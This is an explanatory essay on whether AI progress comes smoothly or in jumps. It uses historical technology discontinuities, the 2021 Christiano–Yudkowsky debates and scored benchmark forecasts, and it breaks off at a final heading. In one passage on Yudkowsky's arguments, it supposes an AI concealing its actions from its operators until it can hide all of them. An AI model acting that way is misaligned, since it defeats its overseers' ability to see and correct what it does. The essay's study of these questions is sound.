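# The 2023–2025 AI benchmark record as a test of continuous and discontinuous takeoff predictions

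## What the takeoff dispute is about, and how a jump is measured

In writing about the future of artificial intelligence (AI), *takeoff* means the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. CeSIA's *1.6 Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, distinguishes takeoff from *timelines*, the question of when advanced AI will arrive. Someone could expect human-level AI only in 2100 and still expect the takeoff to last a week.

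Before 2023, people who worried about advanced AI disagreed over whether it would pass through human level gradually or could jump there with little warning. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a historical survey by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, says the difference matters because a large jump is more likely than gradual progress to shift power, to come sooner than predicted and to be dangerous. Since 2023, AI systems have improved on nearly every test they have been given. Comparing that record with the predictions requires an exact definition of a jump.

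### Speed and steps are separate questions

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) sorted takeoffs by duration. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) lists his categories: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Later writers often used "slow" to mean *continuous* progress at any speed, in which each leading system is only modestly better than the one before.

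Raemon (2024), in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, complained that this usage had led to a lot of wasted argument, and preferred "smooth" and "sharp". A smooth takeoff may well finish at an earlier date than a sharp one, because AI that arrives gradually can help build better AI along the way.

The historical data that AI Impacts collected on other technologies contain all four combinations of speed and shape.

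- **Fast and continuous.** The land speed record had lately been rising by 1.8 mph a year. Around the arrival of jet-propelled cars the rate went to 164 mph a year, but the new records came so close together that none was more than ten years ahead of the average rate across all records. (If one splits the history into several separate trends, steps of 12 to 25 years do appear.)
- **Fast, with a step.** Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only when cold. The warmest known one worked at around 30 kelvin in 1986. A single compound raised the record above 90 kelvin in 1987, and by 1988 it stood near 125.
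- **Slow and continuous.** The rating of the best chess program, on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list, went from 1984 to 2018 without one step of more than ten years.
- **Slow, with a step.** The tallest human structures took seven thousand years to go from 5 to 13 metres. Then, around 2650 BC, Egyptian builders put up the Pyramid of Djoser, at 62.5 metres. Once the tallest pyramid stood, nobody built anything higher for nearly four thousand years.

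So evidence that AI moved quickly from 2023 to 2025 does not by itself favour those who expected a jump.

### The output-doubling definition

The best-known attempt to make "slow takeoff" testable is *Takeoff speeds*, by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018). Christiano defines a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and as fast if the one-year doubling happens without that earlier four-year doubling.

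The world economy would have to grow about 19% a year to double in four years, and 100% to double in one. *Hyperbolic growth*, another post by Christiano, lists its past doublings. The one that ended in AD 1000 took 1,000 years, the next four took 600, 200, 100 and 40 years, and recent ones took about 20 years, which is growth of roughly 3.5% a year. Even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would therefore bring the fastest world economic growth in history.

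The factor of four has a historical basis, and a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would have almost no precedent. Each doubling on that list took at least a third as long as the one before it. AI Impacts checked a longer series and found only two apparent exceptions to the rule that a doubling in *n* years follows an earlier one that took at most 4*n* years. One fell between 4000 and 3000 BC. The other, based on much thinner data, fell between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginnings of agriculture.

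Critics think gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of output, is the wrong thing to watch, partly because it responds late. Steam engines, electric motors and computers all required expensive reorganisation before they raised productivity, and AI could become dangerous during a similar delay. European states ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, well before the growth of world output picked up in the nineteenth century. GDP can also hide the size of a change. If AI makes half of all goods either ten or ten thousand times cheaper and leaves the other half alone, measured output hardly differs between the two cases, because the unchanged half dominates the price of the whole basket.

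A more basic difficulty is that a perfectly smooth curve can count as fast. Suppose that total output is the sum of human output, which stays at 1, and AI output, which multiplies by five every year. When AI output reaches one third, the total is 1.33. A year later AI output is 1.67 and the total is 2.67, so the economy has doubled in a year, after growing by only a third over the previous four years. This is a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition, even though AI output grew at a constant rate throughout. If AI output triples each year instead, the result is almost exactly on the boundary between slow and fast.

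Other researchers define takeoff without using economic output. The slide deck *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* separates how quickly AI's abilities improve from how quickly its impact on the world grows. A four-part report from the funder Open Philanthropy measures the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. This measures ability better than GDP does, but because it is still a measure of duration, it cannot show whether progress from 20% to 100% was steady or came in one jump.

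### Benchmarks, the frontier and the size of a step

Most of the evidence on AI progress comes from *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. In the ImageNet contest, for instance, programs labelled photographs and the score was the share they got wrong. The *frontier* is the best score that any AI system has reached up to a given date. It moves only when somebody releases a better system, so every graph of a frontier looks like a staircase up close. A benchmark stops being useful at *saturation*, when scores are so near the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between systems.

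Since small stairs are everywhere, a *step* has to mean something more: a sudden rise in the level of a measure, well above what its earlier trend predicted. The usual unit for its size is years of earlier progress:

**Years ahead of trend = (new value − value the old trend predicted) ÷ old yearly rate**

The measure comes from AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, which gives a simple example. A quantity stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 a year. Five years later, a new invention raises it to 800. The old trend predicted 610, so the invention is 190 units ahead, or 95 years of progress at the old rate. Because the formula subtracts the progress expected over the intervening years, a sudden return to the trend after a long standstill does not count as a jump.

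The number of years by which a system is ahead of the old trend depends on whether that trend is drawn on a linear or a logarithmic scale. In an invented example, a measure rises from 20 in 2018 to 40 in 2022, and a new system reaches 80 in 2023. On a linear scale, the old trend of 5 a year gives 45 for 2023, so the new system is (80 − 45) ÷ 5 = 7 years ahead. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiplications, the old trend is one doubling every four years. It would have reached 80 in 2026, so the new system is 3 years ahead.

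A logarithmic scale can also enlarge a jump. Suppose a benchmark score rises from 75% to 80% in one year and to 95% in the next. In percentage points, the second gain would have taken 3 years at the earlier pace, so the result is 2 years ahead of trend. On a logarithmic scale of the error rate, the same result is 5.2 years ahead. The error rate fell by one fifth in the first year, from 25% to 20%, and by three quarters in the second, from 20% to 5%. At the earlier pace, the second fall would have taken 6.2 years.

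Neither scale is correct in general. AI Impacts treated trends as linear unless they curved upward, and leaned towards exponential in doubtful cases. The choice of trend can greatly change the measured size of a jump. The SS *Great Eastern*, a nineteenth-century steamship, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it, which put it around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But ship sizes had been following something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that rises towards infinity at a finite date, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

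A *change of slope* is a lasting change in the rate of progress with no sudden rise in level. The table continues the invented measure in two ways from 2022 onward. In one, the measure jumps once and then returns to its old rate of 5 a year. In the other, it rises by 15 a year without a jump. The figures in brackets are years ahead of the old trend.

| Year | Old trend | One step | Change of slope |
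|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 40 | 40 (0) | 40 (0) |
| 2023 | 45 | 80 (7) | 55 (2) |
| 2024 | 50 | 85 (7) | 70 (4) |
| 2025 | 55 | 90 (7) | 85 (6) |
| 2026 | 60 | 95 (7) | 100 (8) |

After a step, the lead over the old trend appears at once and then stays constant, whereas after a change of slope it starts small and keeps widening. A reader with only the figures for 2022 and 2026 could not distinguish the two, and many AI benchmarks have gaps like this or saturate before the later years.

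### How often technologies have jumped

AI Impacts built this measure to find out how common jumps are in technology generally. It collected around ninety suggested cases of abrupt progress from acquaintances, questions on Facebook and Quora, a public bounty, and image searches for abrupt graphs, then looked for usable data. It left about fifty unexamined or unfinished, and the published survey covers 38 trends in 21 areas.

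At each data point, a researcher chose the best description of the earlier trend and calculated how many years ahead of it the new point was. A jump of ten years or more counted as substantial, and one of a hundred years or more as large. Many of these jumps appeared in short or noisy series, where a surprising point means little, so a researcher also judged whether each jump clearly departed from an established trend. AI Impacts calls a jump *robust* if it did.

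The group found 88 substantial steps. Of these, 39 were large, only 20 were robust, and 14 were both. Those 14 came from ten events, because one invention can move several measures at once. The table gives one measure for each event.

| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
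| Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of a military payload | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | Length of bridge span | over 100 |
| Paris Gun (German artillery, First World War) | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First nuclear weapons | Explosive energy per weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile | Speed of a military payload | about 500 |
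| Superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 | Superconducting temperature | 140 |

Some of these steps came from gradual engineering. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, traces the 1919 flight's jump to a threshold. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but none could enter the transatlantic record until its range reached about 1,600 miles. When one did, the record reflected years of gains in speed at once, rising to about four times the speed of the best liner. Grace thinks an observer who followed rocket speeds could likewise have forecast the missile's jump. A step in one measure therefore does not prove that a sudden breakthrough caused it, and the step may be predictable.

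Jumps also tend to coincide with sharp changes in the rate of progress. Grace counted 15 trends out of 38 whose rate changed sharply at some point, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. If the link is real, a jump is a sign that more fast progress will follow, though Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large robust step. This is best read as a loose upper limit on the base rate, because AI Impacts looked for trends that were likely to jump. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate and more informal check, found a "big" discontinuity in 12 of 50 technologies. It assumed that about a third of these would count as large and robust, which would make 4 in 50, or 8%.

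Both percentages cover long stretches of history. In the AI Impacts collection, the average trend had about a 0.1% chance per year of a large robust step, which implies about a 0.3% chance over three years. The chance is probably higher in a field that moves as fast as AI. Although rare, large robust steps accounted for around 14% of all the progress in an average trend.

The kind of measure also matters. Sixteen trends tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, and averaged 4.6 substantial steps each. Six tracked something closer to the product's purpose and had two substantial steps in total, neither of them large. The two AI trends in the survey, chess and ImageNet, had none. Chess ratings were so regular that Grace called a point four years ahead of trend in 2008 "eye-catching". AlexNet, the neural network that won ImageNet in 2012, was a few years ahead of trend,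 but the trend before it covered only two years.

However, AI Impacts' thresholds do not work for most modern AI benchmarks, because a percentage score cannot exceed 100%. Suppose the best score on a benchmark is 40% and has been rising by 10 points a year. On that trend, the next year's score would be 50%, so even a perfect score would be only 50 points, or five years, ahead. A ten-year step would be impossible. On benchmarks like this, a lead of two or three years already deserves attention, and the absence of a ten-year step is not evidence that progress was smooth.

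## What each side predicted before 2023

The fullest record of the dispute is a series of online chats from the autumn of 2021. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had long warned of a sudden takeoff. Paul Christiano had argued for a gradual one in "Takeoff speeds". On 14 September they debated that essay passage by passage. A week later they and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, looked for near-term forecasts to bet on, and Cotra tried to state each man's view in terms the other would accept. The three continued the search in a follow-up chat, which the researcher Carl Shulman joined. In November Christiano and Yudkowsky argued over a new result that Yudkowsky at first thought refuted Christiano's view.

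The chats are informal, and both men revised their numbers as they typed. But they made these predictions more than a year before GPT-4, so they could not have fitted them to later results.

### The 2008 debate with Hanson

Yudkowsky had debated the same subject with the economist Robin Hanson in 2008. Yudkowsky held that a single AI project might improve itself so fast that it left the rest of the world behind, a process he called "foom". Hanson expected progress to come from many specialised systems and to spread across many firms.

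In 2021 Yudkowsky told Christiano that events had refuted Hanson. As he recalled the argument, Hanson's side had expected AI to stay specialised, skill at games like Go to improve smoothly, and any leading system to have a rival nearly as good. His counterexamples were DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, OpenAI's language model GPT-3, and AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. He said he had also been wrong about 2015 to 2020, because events had gone further in his direction than he had expected. He thought arguing with Hanson had made him too cautious about how early AI would generalise.

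This is Yudkowsky's own account, and he admitted that Hanson did not seem surprised by events. Christiano drew the opposite conclusion from the same five years. He said that, as far as anyone could draw forecasts from Yudkowsky's views, those forecasts had been "much more wrong than right".

### Christiano's working rules

"Takeoff speeds" begins with the claim that before any incredibly intelligent AI arrives, a slightly worse one will already have changed the world almost as much. Christiano's reason was largely economic. If someone can raise the money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was worthwhile for someone to spend half as much on an AI that could only transform it. By the same reasoning, he expected AI that is mediocre at improving AI to arrive before AI that is great at it.

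When Christiano and Yudkowsky spoke in November 2021, Christiano reduced his view to two working rules:

- If many people are working on a domain and making slow, steady progress, giant jumps are surprising, and most of the progress will not come from them.
- If a domain is worth a lot of money, many people will generally be working on it.

He described both as claims about what is typically true, so a single exception would not refute them. They also allow for large jumps in neglected fields. He ranked some fields from least to most crowded, starting with learning Atari games with very little practice, then language modelling in 2016, then language modelling and computer vision in 2021. He expected anything close to transformative AI to be far more crowded than any of these. He estimated that even language modelling in 2021 was three to four orders of magnitude smaller than the semiconductor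 industry. A jump in language modelling after 2023, when the field had much more money, should therefore surprise him more than the same jump in 2021.

In the follow-up chat, Christiano gave a threshold for "giant". He would be surprised by a clever innovation that improved results more than quadrupling spending on computing power would, and he expected that threshold to fall over time. Yudkowsky asked whether the transformer, the 2017 neural-network design behind modern language models, would have passed it. Christiano estimated from the original paper that the gain was equivalent to about 100 times the computing power for English–German translation and about 10 times for English–French. This surprised him, and he counted both the transformer and AlphaFold as evidence against his view.

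He kept the prediction anyway because he thought such wins were getting smaller as fields grew. He considered the transformer a much smaller jump than AlexNet and expected later jumps to be smaller still. He said it would be "a significant strike" against him if DeepMind beat Google's own researchers at translation by a factor of ten in computing power within the next year.

### Slowly through the human range

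Christiano thought Yudkowsky's view implied that AI would go quickly from much worse than humans to much better. He thought AI would likely "move slowly through the human range on many tasks". In any given domain, he expected AI systems to become gradually more useful until their output was comparable to human output. From that point, one could estimate the remaining time to takeoff from how long AI takes to double its impact, which he put at about a year rather than weeks.

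He did expect a fairly rapid acceleration around the crossover, for the same reason as in the earlier example of an economy that combines steady human output with fast-growing AI output. The trend would steepen without a sudden jump. His main example of this pattern was coding assistants.

"Slowly" here means years. Christiano suggested measuring AI's progress through the human range by the time it takes to go from the 10,000th-best chess player to the tenth-best, or from the work of an engineer paid $50,000 a year to that of one paid $500,000. In chess and Go, going from strong amateur to best human had taken decades. He expected newer tasks, such as going from an average high-school student to a medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, to take years. An AI that crosses the human range in two or three years therefore does not contradict his prediction, although many people would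 call that fast.

### What would have changed Christiano's mind

Yudkowsky pressed Christiano to name events that would seriously challenge his view before transformative AI was obviously close. Christiano's general answer was a big application that came from a clever insight in an uncrowded field. For example, he would have been very surprised if a small team's trick for learning Atari games had turned out to be crucial for robotics, where much larger and better-funded teams were working.

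The follow-up chat produced more examples, including AI that could fully replace human programmers while total investment in improving it stayed small, and a DeepMind demonstration that created ten times more value than it had cost to develop. He also said it would generally favour Yudkowsky if plain scaling got stuck and a clever idea then made "crazy stuff happen".

Cotra suggested that strong upward breaks on benchmarks should count as evidence for Yudkowsky's view, especially breaks in the relation between model size and performance. Christiano agreed that any big break of that kind would be significant evidence. If a laboratory spends 100 times more on its next model, the score may jump over time but still fit the earlier relation between size and performance exactly. Christiano and colleagues agreed that a series of such announcements would be business as usual. Christiano added that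 it could not last, because spending 100 times more is easy when it means $1 million but not feasible when it means $10 billion, except for the most important tasks. Dates and scores alone cannot test this part of his view.

### Yudkowsky on precursors and impact

Yudkowsky accepted that every powerful AI would have precursors, but denied that their impact had to be proportional to how much of its technology they shared. "Takeoff speeds" seemed to him to rest on the intuition that a design with 95% of the technology should have at least 10% of the effect, and he offered counterexamples. Chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's "technology" but far less than 10% of humanity's effect on the environment. A year before Bitcoin, there was no cryptocurrency with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. The Wright brothers built prototypes, but these were not aeroplanes that flew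 80% slower.

Yudkowsky gave several reasons why partial progress toward powerful AI might not bring proportional results. An AI built on 19 of the 20 necessary insights need not have 95% of the later system's intelligence. Even if ability rises smoothly, its usefulness may not. An AI that can hide 95% of its actions from its operators has good reason to do nothing, while one that can hide all of them is free to act. Self-improvement could also take off once it passes a critical point, as a nuclear chain reaction does. And regulation might keep weaker AI from having much effect. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little if approval still takes years. For this reason, he expected world output to stay on trend until very near the end.

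The chimpanzee example drew the most argument. Christiano replied that the ability to do science or run an economy appeared abruptly because evolution had not been selecting for it. AI developers do select for usefulness, he argued, and what many people are trying to improve tends to improve gradually. Yudkowsky thought this explained away the one known case without giving a positive reason to expect gradual progress. He argued that if evolution got from apes to humans with a modest number of genetic changes, then there is some design in which a small change opens up many abilities at once, and AI researchers might find it too.

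Rob Bensinger of MIRI raised a related objection to historical surveys like the one by AI Impacts: whether a radically better algorithm exists is a fact about computer science, and it is hard to see how the lengths of bridges are relevant. Shulman answered that the historical record shows how technological ideas are distributed. With thousands or millions of contributors, progress usually comes from many small advances, and past computer science fits this pattern. He argued that AI feeding back into its own development could produce wild acceleration without any further assumption, and that adding an unprecedented algorithmic leap at the same moment would require a "separate, additional miracle".

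Shulman's answer supports a low prior probability for a jump, but it does not refute Bensinger's point, because direct evidence about how AI systems work could outweigh a base rate from other technologies.

Cotra stated the disagreement more narrowly. Both men accepted that an AI able to go through a full takeoff by itself in two hours would come after one that needed two years. Christiano thought the slower system would arrive years earlier, while Yudkowsky doubted that it would clearly arrive even two years earlier. No system from 2023 to 2025 could carry out a takeoff at either speed, so the benchmark record is only indirect evidence on this question.

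### What Yudkowsky expected along the way

Yudkowsky said he was more confident about what would happen after AI passed the threshold. He thought the period before it was mostly hard to predict, and he was willing to assume that existing trends would continue. If a dataset already showed two years of steady progress, he would not necessarily bet that the trend would break.

Yudkowsky did make some predictions that differed from Christiano's in degree. He offered one "weak general" prediction that the time between AI's first competence at a narrow task and its surpassing the best humans would keep shrinking, as it had from chess to Go. Christiano also expected this time to shrink, so only numerical forecasts could distinguish their views on this point. Yudkowsky also expected more advances as large as the transformer than Christiano did, and more trends to break upward across a broad range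 of technologies.

Yudkowsky and Christiano differed most sharply over scaling. Yudkowsky thought that enlarging models like GPT-3 would not produce general intelligence, and that it would take at least one more big insight, perhaps two to four. Christiano thought that more layers, and perhaps a change in the training objective, would be enough. But they had trouble agreeing on what counted as a big insight. When Christiano listed possible architecture changes, Yudkowsky rated several as large, and Christiano pointed out that by this standard the field was already making more than one big change a year.

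Yudkowsky expected smooth benchmarks because developers aim at published scores, so a score may stay on trend while losing its connection with the ability it is supposed to measure. He expected people's impressions of a system's intelligence to be harder to game, but also much harder to measure or bet on. A smooth benchmark record is therefore only weak evidence against him, much weaker than a record full of sudden breaks would have been against Christiano.

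### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

Yudkowsky's favourite recent example of a jump was AlphaGo. Christiano and colleagues checked the numbers, and Christiano first measured progress in "stones", the unit of Go's handicap system. Go programs gained about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015 and reached a strong amateur level by 2012. The first AlphaGo to beat a professional came about four years later and was four or five stones stronger, though one of those stones came from extra computing power during play. By this measure, AlphaGo was roughly on trend.

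AlphaZero, DeepMind's next system, was not. (Christiano's figures are for AlphaGo Zero, the version that played only Go.) It gained about eight more stones, and he put it five or six years ahead of trend. He then repeated the calculation in Elo points, a rating scale on which a 200-point advantage means that the stronger player can expect to score about 76%. AlphaZero stood about 3,200 points above the best system of 2012, and earlier programs had been gaining about 200 points a year. Over the five years to 2017, the old trend predicted a gain of 1,000 points:

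**(3,200 − 1,000) ÷ 200 = 11 years ahead of trend**

Christiano subtracted at least two years for extra hardware, and some more because games between versions of the same program tend to exaggerate rating differences, which left seven to nine years. He later settled on about ten, which he conceded was "just a lot bigger than 5". Ten years is a substantial jump by AI Impacts' standard.

Yudkowsky distrusted the calculation in stones, because in hindsight one can always search for a unit that makes events look predictable. Christiano answered that the graph of earlier progress dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. Yudkowsky also recalled that skilled forecasters had given AlphaGo a 20% chance of beating the champion Lee Sedol, and that he had not disagreed with them.

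By the end, Christiano and Yudkowsky were no longer far apart on the size of the jump, but they still disagreed about what it meant for AI in general. Christiano thought that large gains were available in Go because hardly anyone had invested in it. Individuals had written the Go programs before a large corporate laboratory took over. Yudkowsky replied that important inventions often come from parts of a big field where few people work. Other companies were spending billions on better software in 2015, but no comparable team was building anything like AlphaGo.

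The jump in Go, equal to ten years of earlier progress, shows that deep learning can produce large jumps on a well-defined measure. It doesn't test Christiano's rule about crowded fields, because Go was not a crowded field.

### EfficientZero

On 3 November 2021, Yudkowsky brought up EfficientZero, a new system that had learned to play Atari games from only 100,000 frames, or about two hours of play. DeepMind had trained its MuZero system on 200 million frames. If MuZero needed all of them to match EfficientZero, the new method used data up to 2,000 times more efficiently. Yudkowsky suggested that this, if true, was "straight-up falsifying" Christiano's view.

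Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, soon gave a lower estimate. He guessed that the most efficient version of MuZero would need about four times as many frames as EfficientZero to reach the same level. Christiano suspected that the true gain was larger, but thought even a fourfold gain unremarkable. He roughly guessed that the best methods had improved fourfold two years before and twofold the year after, or eightfold over the two years. At that pace, a fourfold gain would have taken 16 months. If EfficientZero achieved it in 12, it was four months ahead of trend. A hundredfold gain in the same time would have been more than three years ahead.

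Yudkowsky explained that he had first been thinking of a tenfold to hundredfold gain. He agreed that a fourfold gain over two years was the normal speed of software improvement and did not challenge Christiano's view at all. Nobody established the true figure. One of the paper's authors told Yudkowsky that the team had not run the comparison because it would have cost too much.

Other details also supported Christiano's view. DeepMind had not been focusing on learning from so few frames, and it published a similar method within days. Yudkowsky conceded that Christiano had won "a Bayes point", meaning the outcome was a little more likely on Christiano's view than on his own.

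Yudkowsky pointed out that if Christiano could excuse a large jump because few people had worked on the problem, then few people might also be working on the research that leads to dangerous AI. Christiano agreed that his view depends on the decisive work taking place in the mainstream.

Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy asked how large an improvement would have to be to set off a takeoff. Yudkowsky said a gain of only 20% might do it, if it made something possible that had been impossible before. Such a gain would barely show on an existing benchmark.

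### Why they found so few bets

Christiano offered to bet on almost anything: benchmark scores, the revenue of coding tools, wages, the size of training runs. Yudkowsky declined most of it because over a few years he would have extrapolated the same trends. Cotra proposed a basket of benchmarks and a wager on how many would break upward, relative to model size, within two or three years. Yudkowsky liked the principle but expected the terms to defeat them. Each man thought that his own view described the ordinary world, so each would look up how often trends had broken in the past and arrive at much the same number. (They did agree on one wager, about olympiad mathematics.)

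Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed most clearly about the final stage of AI development, but a bet on it would have been useless because Yudkowsky could not collect if he won only when the world ended. Earlier events could more easily favour Christiano. Yudkowsky volunteered that spending more than $50 billion on a single model would fit Christiano's view slightly better than his own, and that spending $10 trillion would fit it much better. He found it hard to name an equally visible event that would favour his own view.

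Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed whether a machine would prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, before the world economy was growing by 7% a year. Christiano gave this a one-in-three chance. Yudkowsky thought it more likely, but mainly because he doubted that the economy would ever grow that fast. Christiano then decided that an early proof would not surprise him much.

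Christiano also predicted how they would disagree over future evidence. He expected no jump in any measure that people were already tracking. Yudkowsky would point to new abilities that nobody had been measuring, and he would reply that these were not yet valuable. Christiano complained, with some justification, that Yudkowsky could not both decline to make predictions and claim that events kept proving him right. Despite the lack of bets, their views differ in how often trends should break and how large the breaks should be, and testing this requires many measures.

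The table lists the claims that evidence from 2023 to 2025 could count for or against. An asterisk marks a test that follows from the claim but that neither man proposed in this form.

| Claim | Who held it | How firmly | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giant jumps are rare in crowded fields, and most progress there is gradual | Christiano | Firmly, as a claim about typical cases | Repeated steps worth several years of progress on measures that many teams were trying to improve* |
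| Single innovations in crowded fields will be worth less and less, soon under four times the computing power | Christiano | Fairly firmly, though the transformer had surprised him | A small team matching the best existing results with a tenth of the computing power |
| Performance will keep following model size | Christiano | Firmly | A big break in the relation between size and performance |
| AI will move through the human range over years on many tasks | Christiano | "Likely" | AI going from clearly below ordinary human performance to above the best within months, on many tasks* |
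| Highly valuable applications will come from well-funded, crowded fields | Christiano | Very firmly | A big application that comes from a clever insight in a neglected field |
| The time from first competence to superhuman performance will keep shrinking | Yudkowsky | Weakly, by his own description | Passages through the human range that take as long as in Go, or longer* |
| Trends will break upward more often than Christiano expects, with more wins as large as the transformer | Yudkowsky | Moderately, and without naming which trends | Several years in which nearly all gains come from scale and small refinements* |
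| Scaling up models like GPT-3 will not produce general intelligence without at least one more big insight | Yudkowsky | Fairly firmly | General human-level ability from a larger model with only minor changes* |
| Precursors with most of the technology may have little of the impact, until AI crosses a threshold | Yudkowsky | Very firmly | Little that could happen before the threshold; 10% annual world growth clearly due to AI would favour Christiano |

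## Scored forecasts: faster than expected is not the same as discontinuous

Christiano and Yudkowsky found few bets to make, but other people made dated, numerical forecasts of AI progress in the same years, and many have now resolved. Several of the early ones were far too low. Those misses don't necessarily favor the side that expected jumps, because a forecaster can also badly underestimate a steady trend.

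### Steinhardt's contest on MATH and MMLU

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, set up a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Between 60 and 70 forecasters predicted the best AI score on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. MATH consists of mathematics competition problems that are not multiple-choice. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exams, from high-school to professional level. The other two benchmarks test vision, one with short videos and the other with images altered to mislead the system.

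| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition (Something Something v2) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images (adversarial CIFAR-10) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU scores fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals, while both vision scores fell inside. AI did worse than forecast on altered images.

The best MATH score in August 2021 was 6.9%. The forecasters expected 52% by 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly fast. Alexander Wei, one of his doctoral students, predicted only 30% by July 2025 and thought everyone else was too optimistic. AI passed Wei's figure three years early. Wei recalled the forecast in July 2025, when he announced that an experimental OpenAI model had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

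Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, also underestimated progress on MATH. Steinhardt paid the group about $2,500 for a forecast of the 2026 score, with no limit on the forecast's shape. The score that AI reached in 2022, 50.3%, was around the 75th percentile of that forecast, so Samotsvety thought there was roughly a three-in-four chance that AI would still be below 50.3% four years later. This suggests that the Hypermind forecasts weren't too low just because people made little effort for prizes of about $20 per person per question, or because the interface limited how wide a range they could enter.

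Eli Lifland, another forecaster, thought the interface might have made the difference on MMLU, but he was 90% sure that the MATH result would have exceeded his 95th percentile anyway.

### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. Its participants were 80 superforecasters, who are generalists with strong forecasting track records, and 89 experts. They worked through four stages, with incentives to forecast accurately and to write arguments that improved others' forecasts. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, more than four months before GPT-4 was released.

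FRI later scored the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
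| Gold-medal performance at the mathematical olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

These people did not underestimate technology in general. Both groups expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was. Their median forecasts were $3.50 and $4.50 per kilogram, and the actual price was $7.50. They also overestimated, by a factor of at least 30, how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air.

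Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. FRI points out that the algorithm did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. Its overall performance therefore does not show that extending the trend would have predicted the AI scores.

### Three ways for a forecast to be too low

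AI can beat a forecast because the forecaster assumed too low a rate of progress from the start, because the rate rose after the forecast, or because the score jumped. All three could appear under the headline "AI beats forecasts", but only a jump is the kind of event Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about.

The table shows two invented benchmarks, both of which start at 10% in 2021.

| Year | Highest forecast for A | Actual score on A | Forecast for B | Actual score on B |
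|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2022 | 18 | 22 | 20 | 12 |
| 2023 | 26 | 34 | 30 | 14 |
| 2024 | 34 | 46 | 40 | 46 |
| 2025 | 42 | 58 | 50 | 50 |

On benchmark A, the score rises by exactly 12 points a year. Three forecasters have no earlier scores to go by, and predict rises of 4, 6 and 8 points a year. Their forecasts fall further below the actual score each year, and by 2025 even the highest is 16 points too low, although the score never rises suddenly.

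On benchmark B, the forecaster expects 10 points a year and predicts the 2025 score exactly. But the score had been rising by only 2 points a year, which would have taken it to 16% in 2024. The system that scored 46% that year was therefore (46 − 16) ÷ 2 = 15 years ahead of trend, a jump that checking only the 2025 forecast would miss.

A change of slope falls between these cases. A forecaster who reads the old trend correctly and extends it will still predict scores that are too low. Distinguishing this case from benchmark A requires scores from before the forecast, which new benchmarks rarely have.

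Ajeya Cotra's attempt to date transformative AI from the computing power of the brain assumed too low a rate of algorithmic progress. She expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year. Scott Alexander, in a retrospective that a commenter quotes under the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), puts the true figure at 200%. Cotra's estimate came mainly from research on an easy task, matching AlexNet, where researchers had already found the simplest improvements. Over three years, steady growth of 30% multiplies efficiency by 2.2 and steady growth of 200% multiplies it by 27, so a forecast can be far too low without any jump in progress.

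Forecasts can also miss because the test has changed. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared seven AI systems that had results on both the old and new versions of a test by METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI can complete. A system with twice another's result on the old version typically had about 2.3 times the other's result on the new one. With only seven systems, the true figure could be anywhere from 2.0 to 2.6. Someone who joined the old and new results into one series would see progress speed up partly because METR had changed its tasks.

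### How much of the MATH surprise was one model

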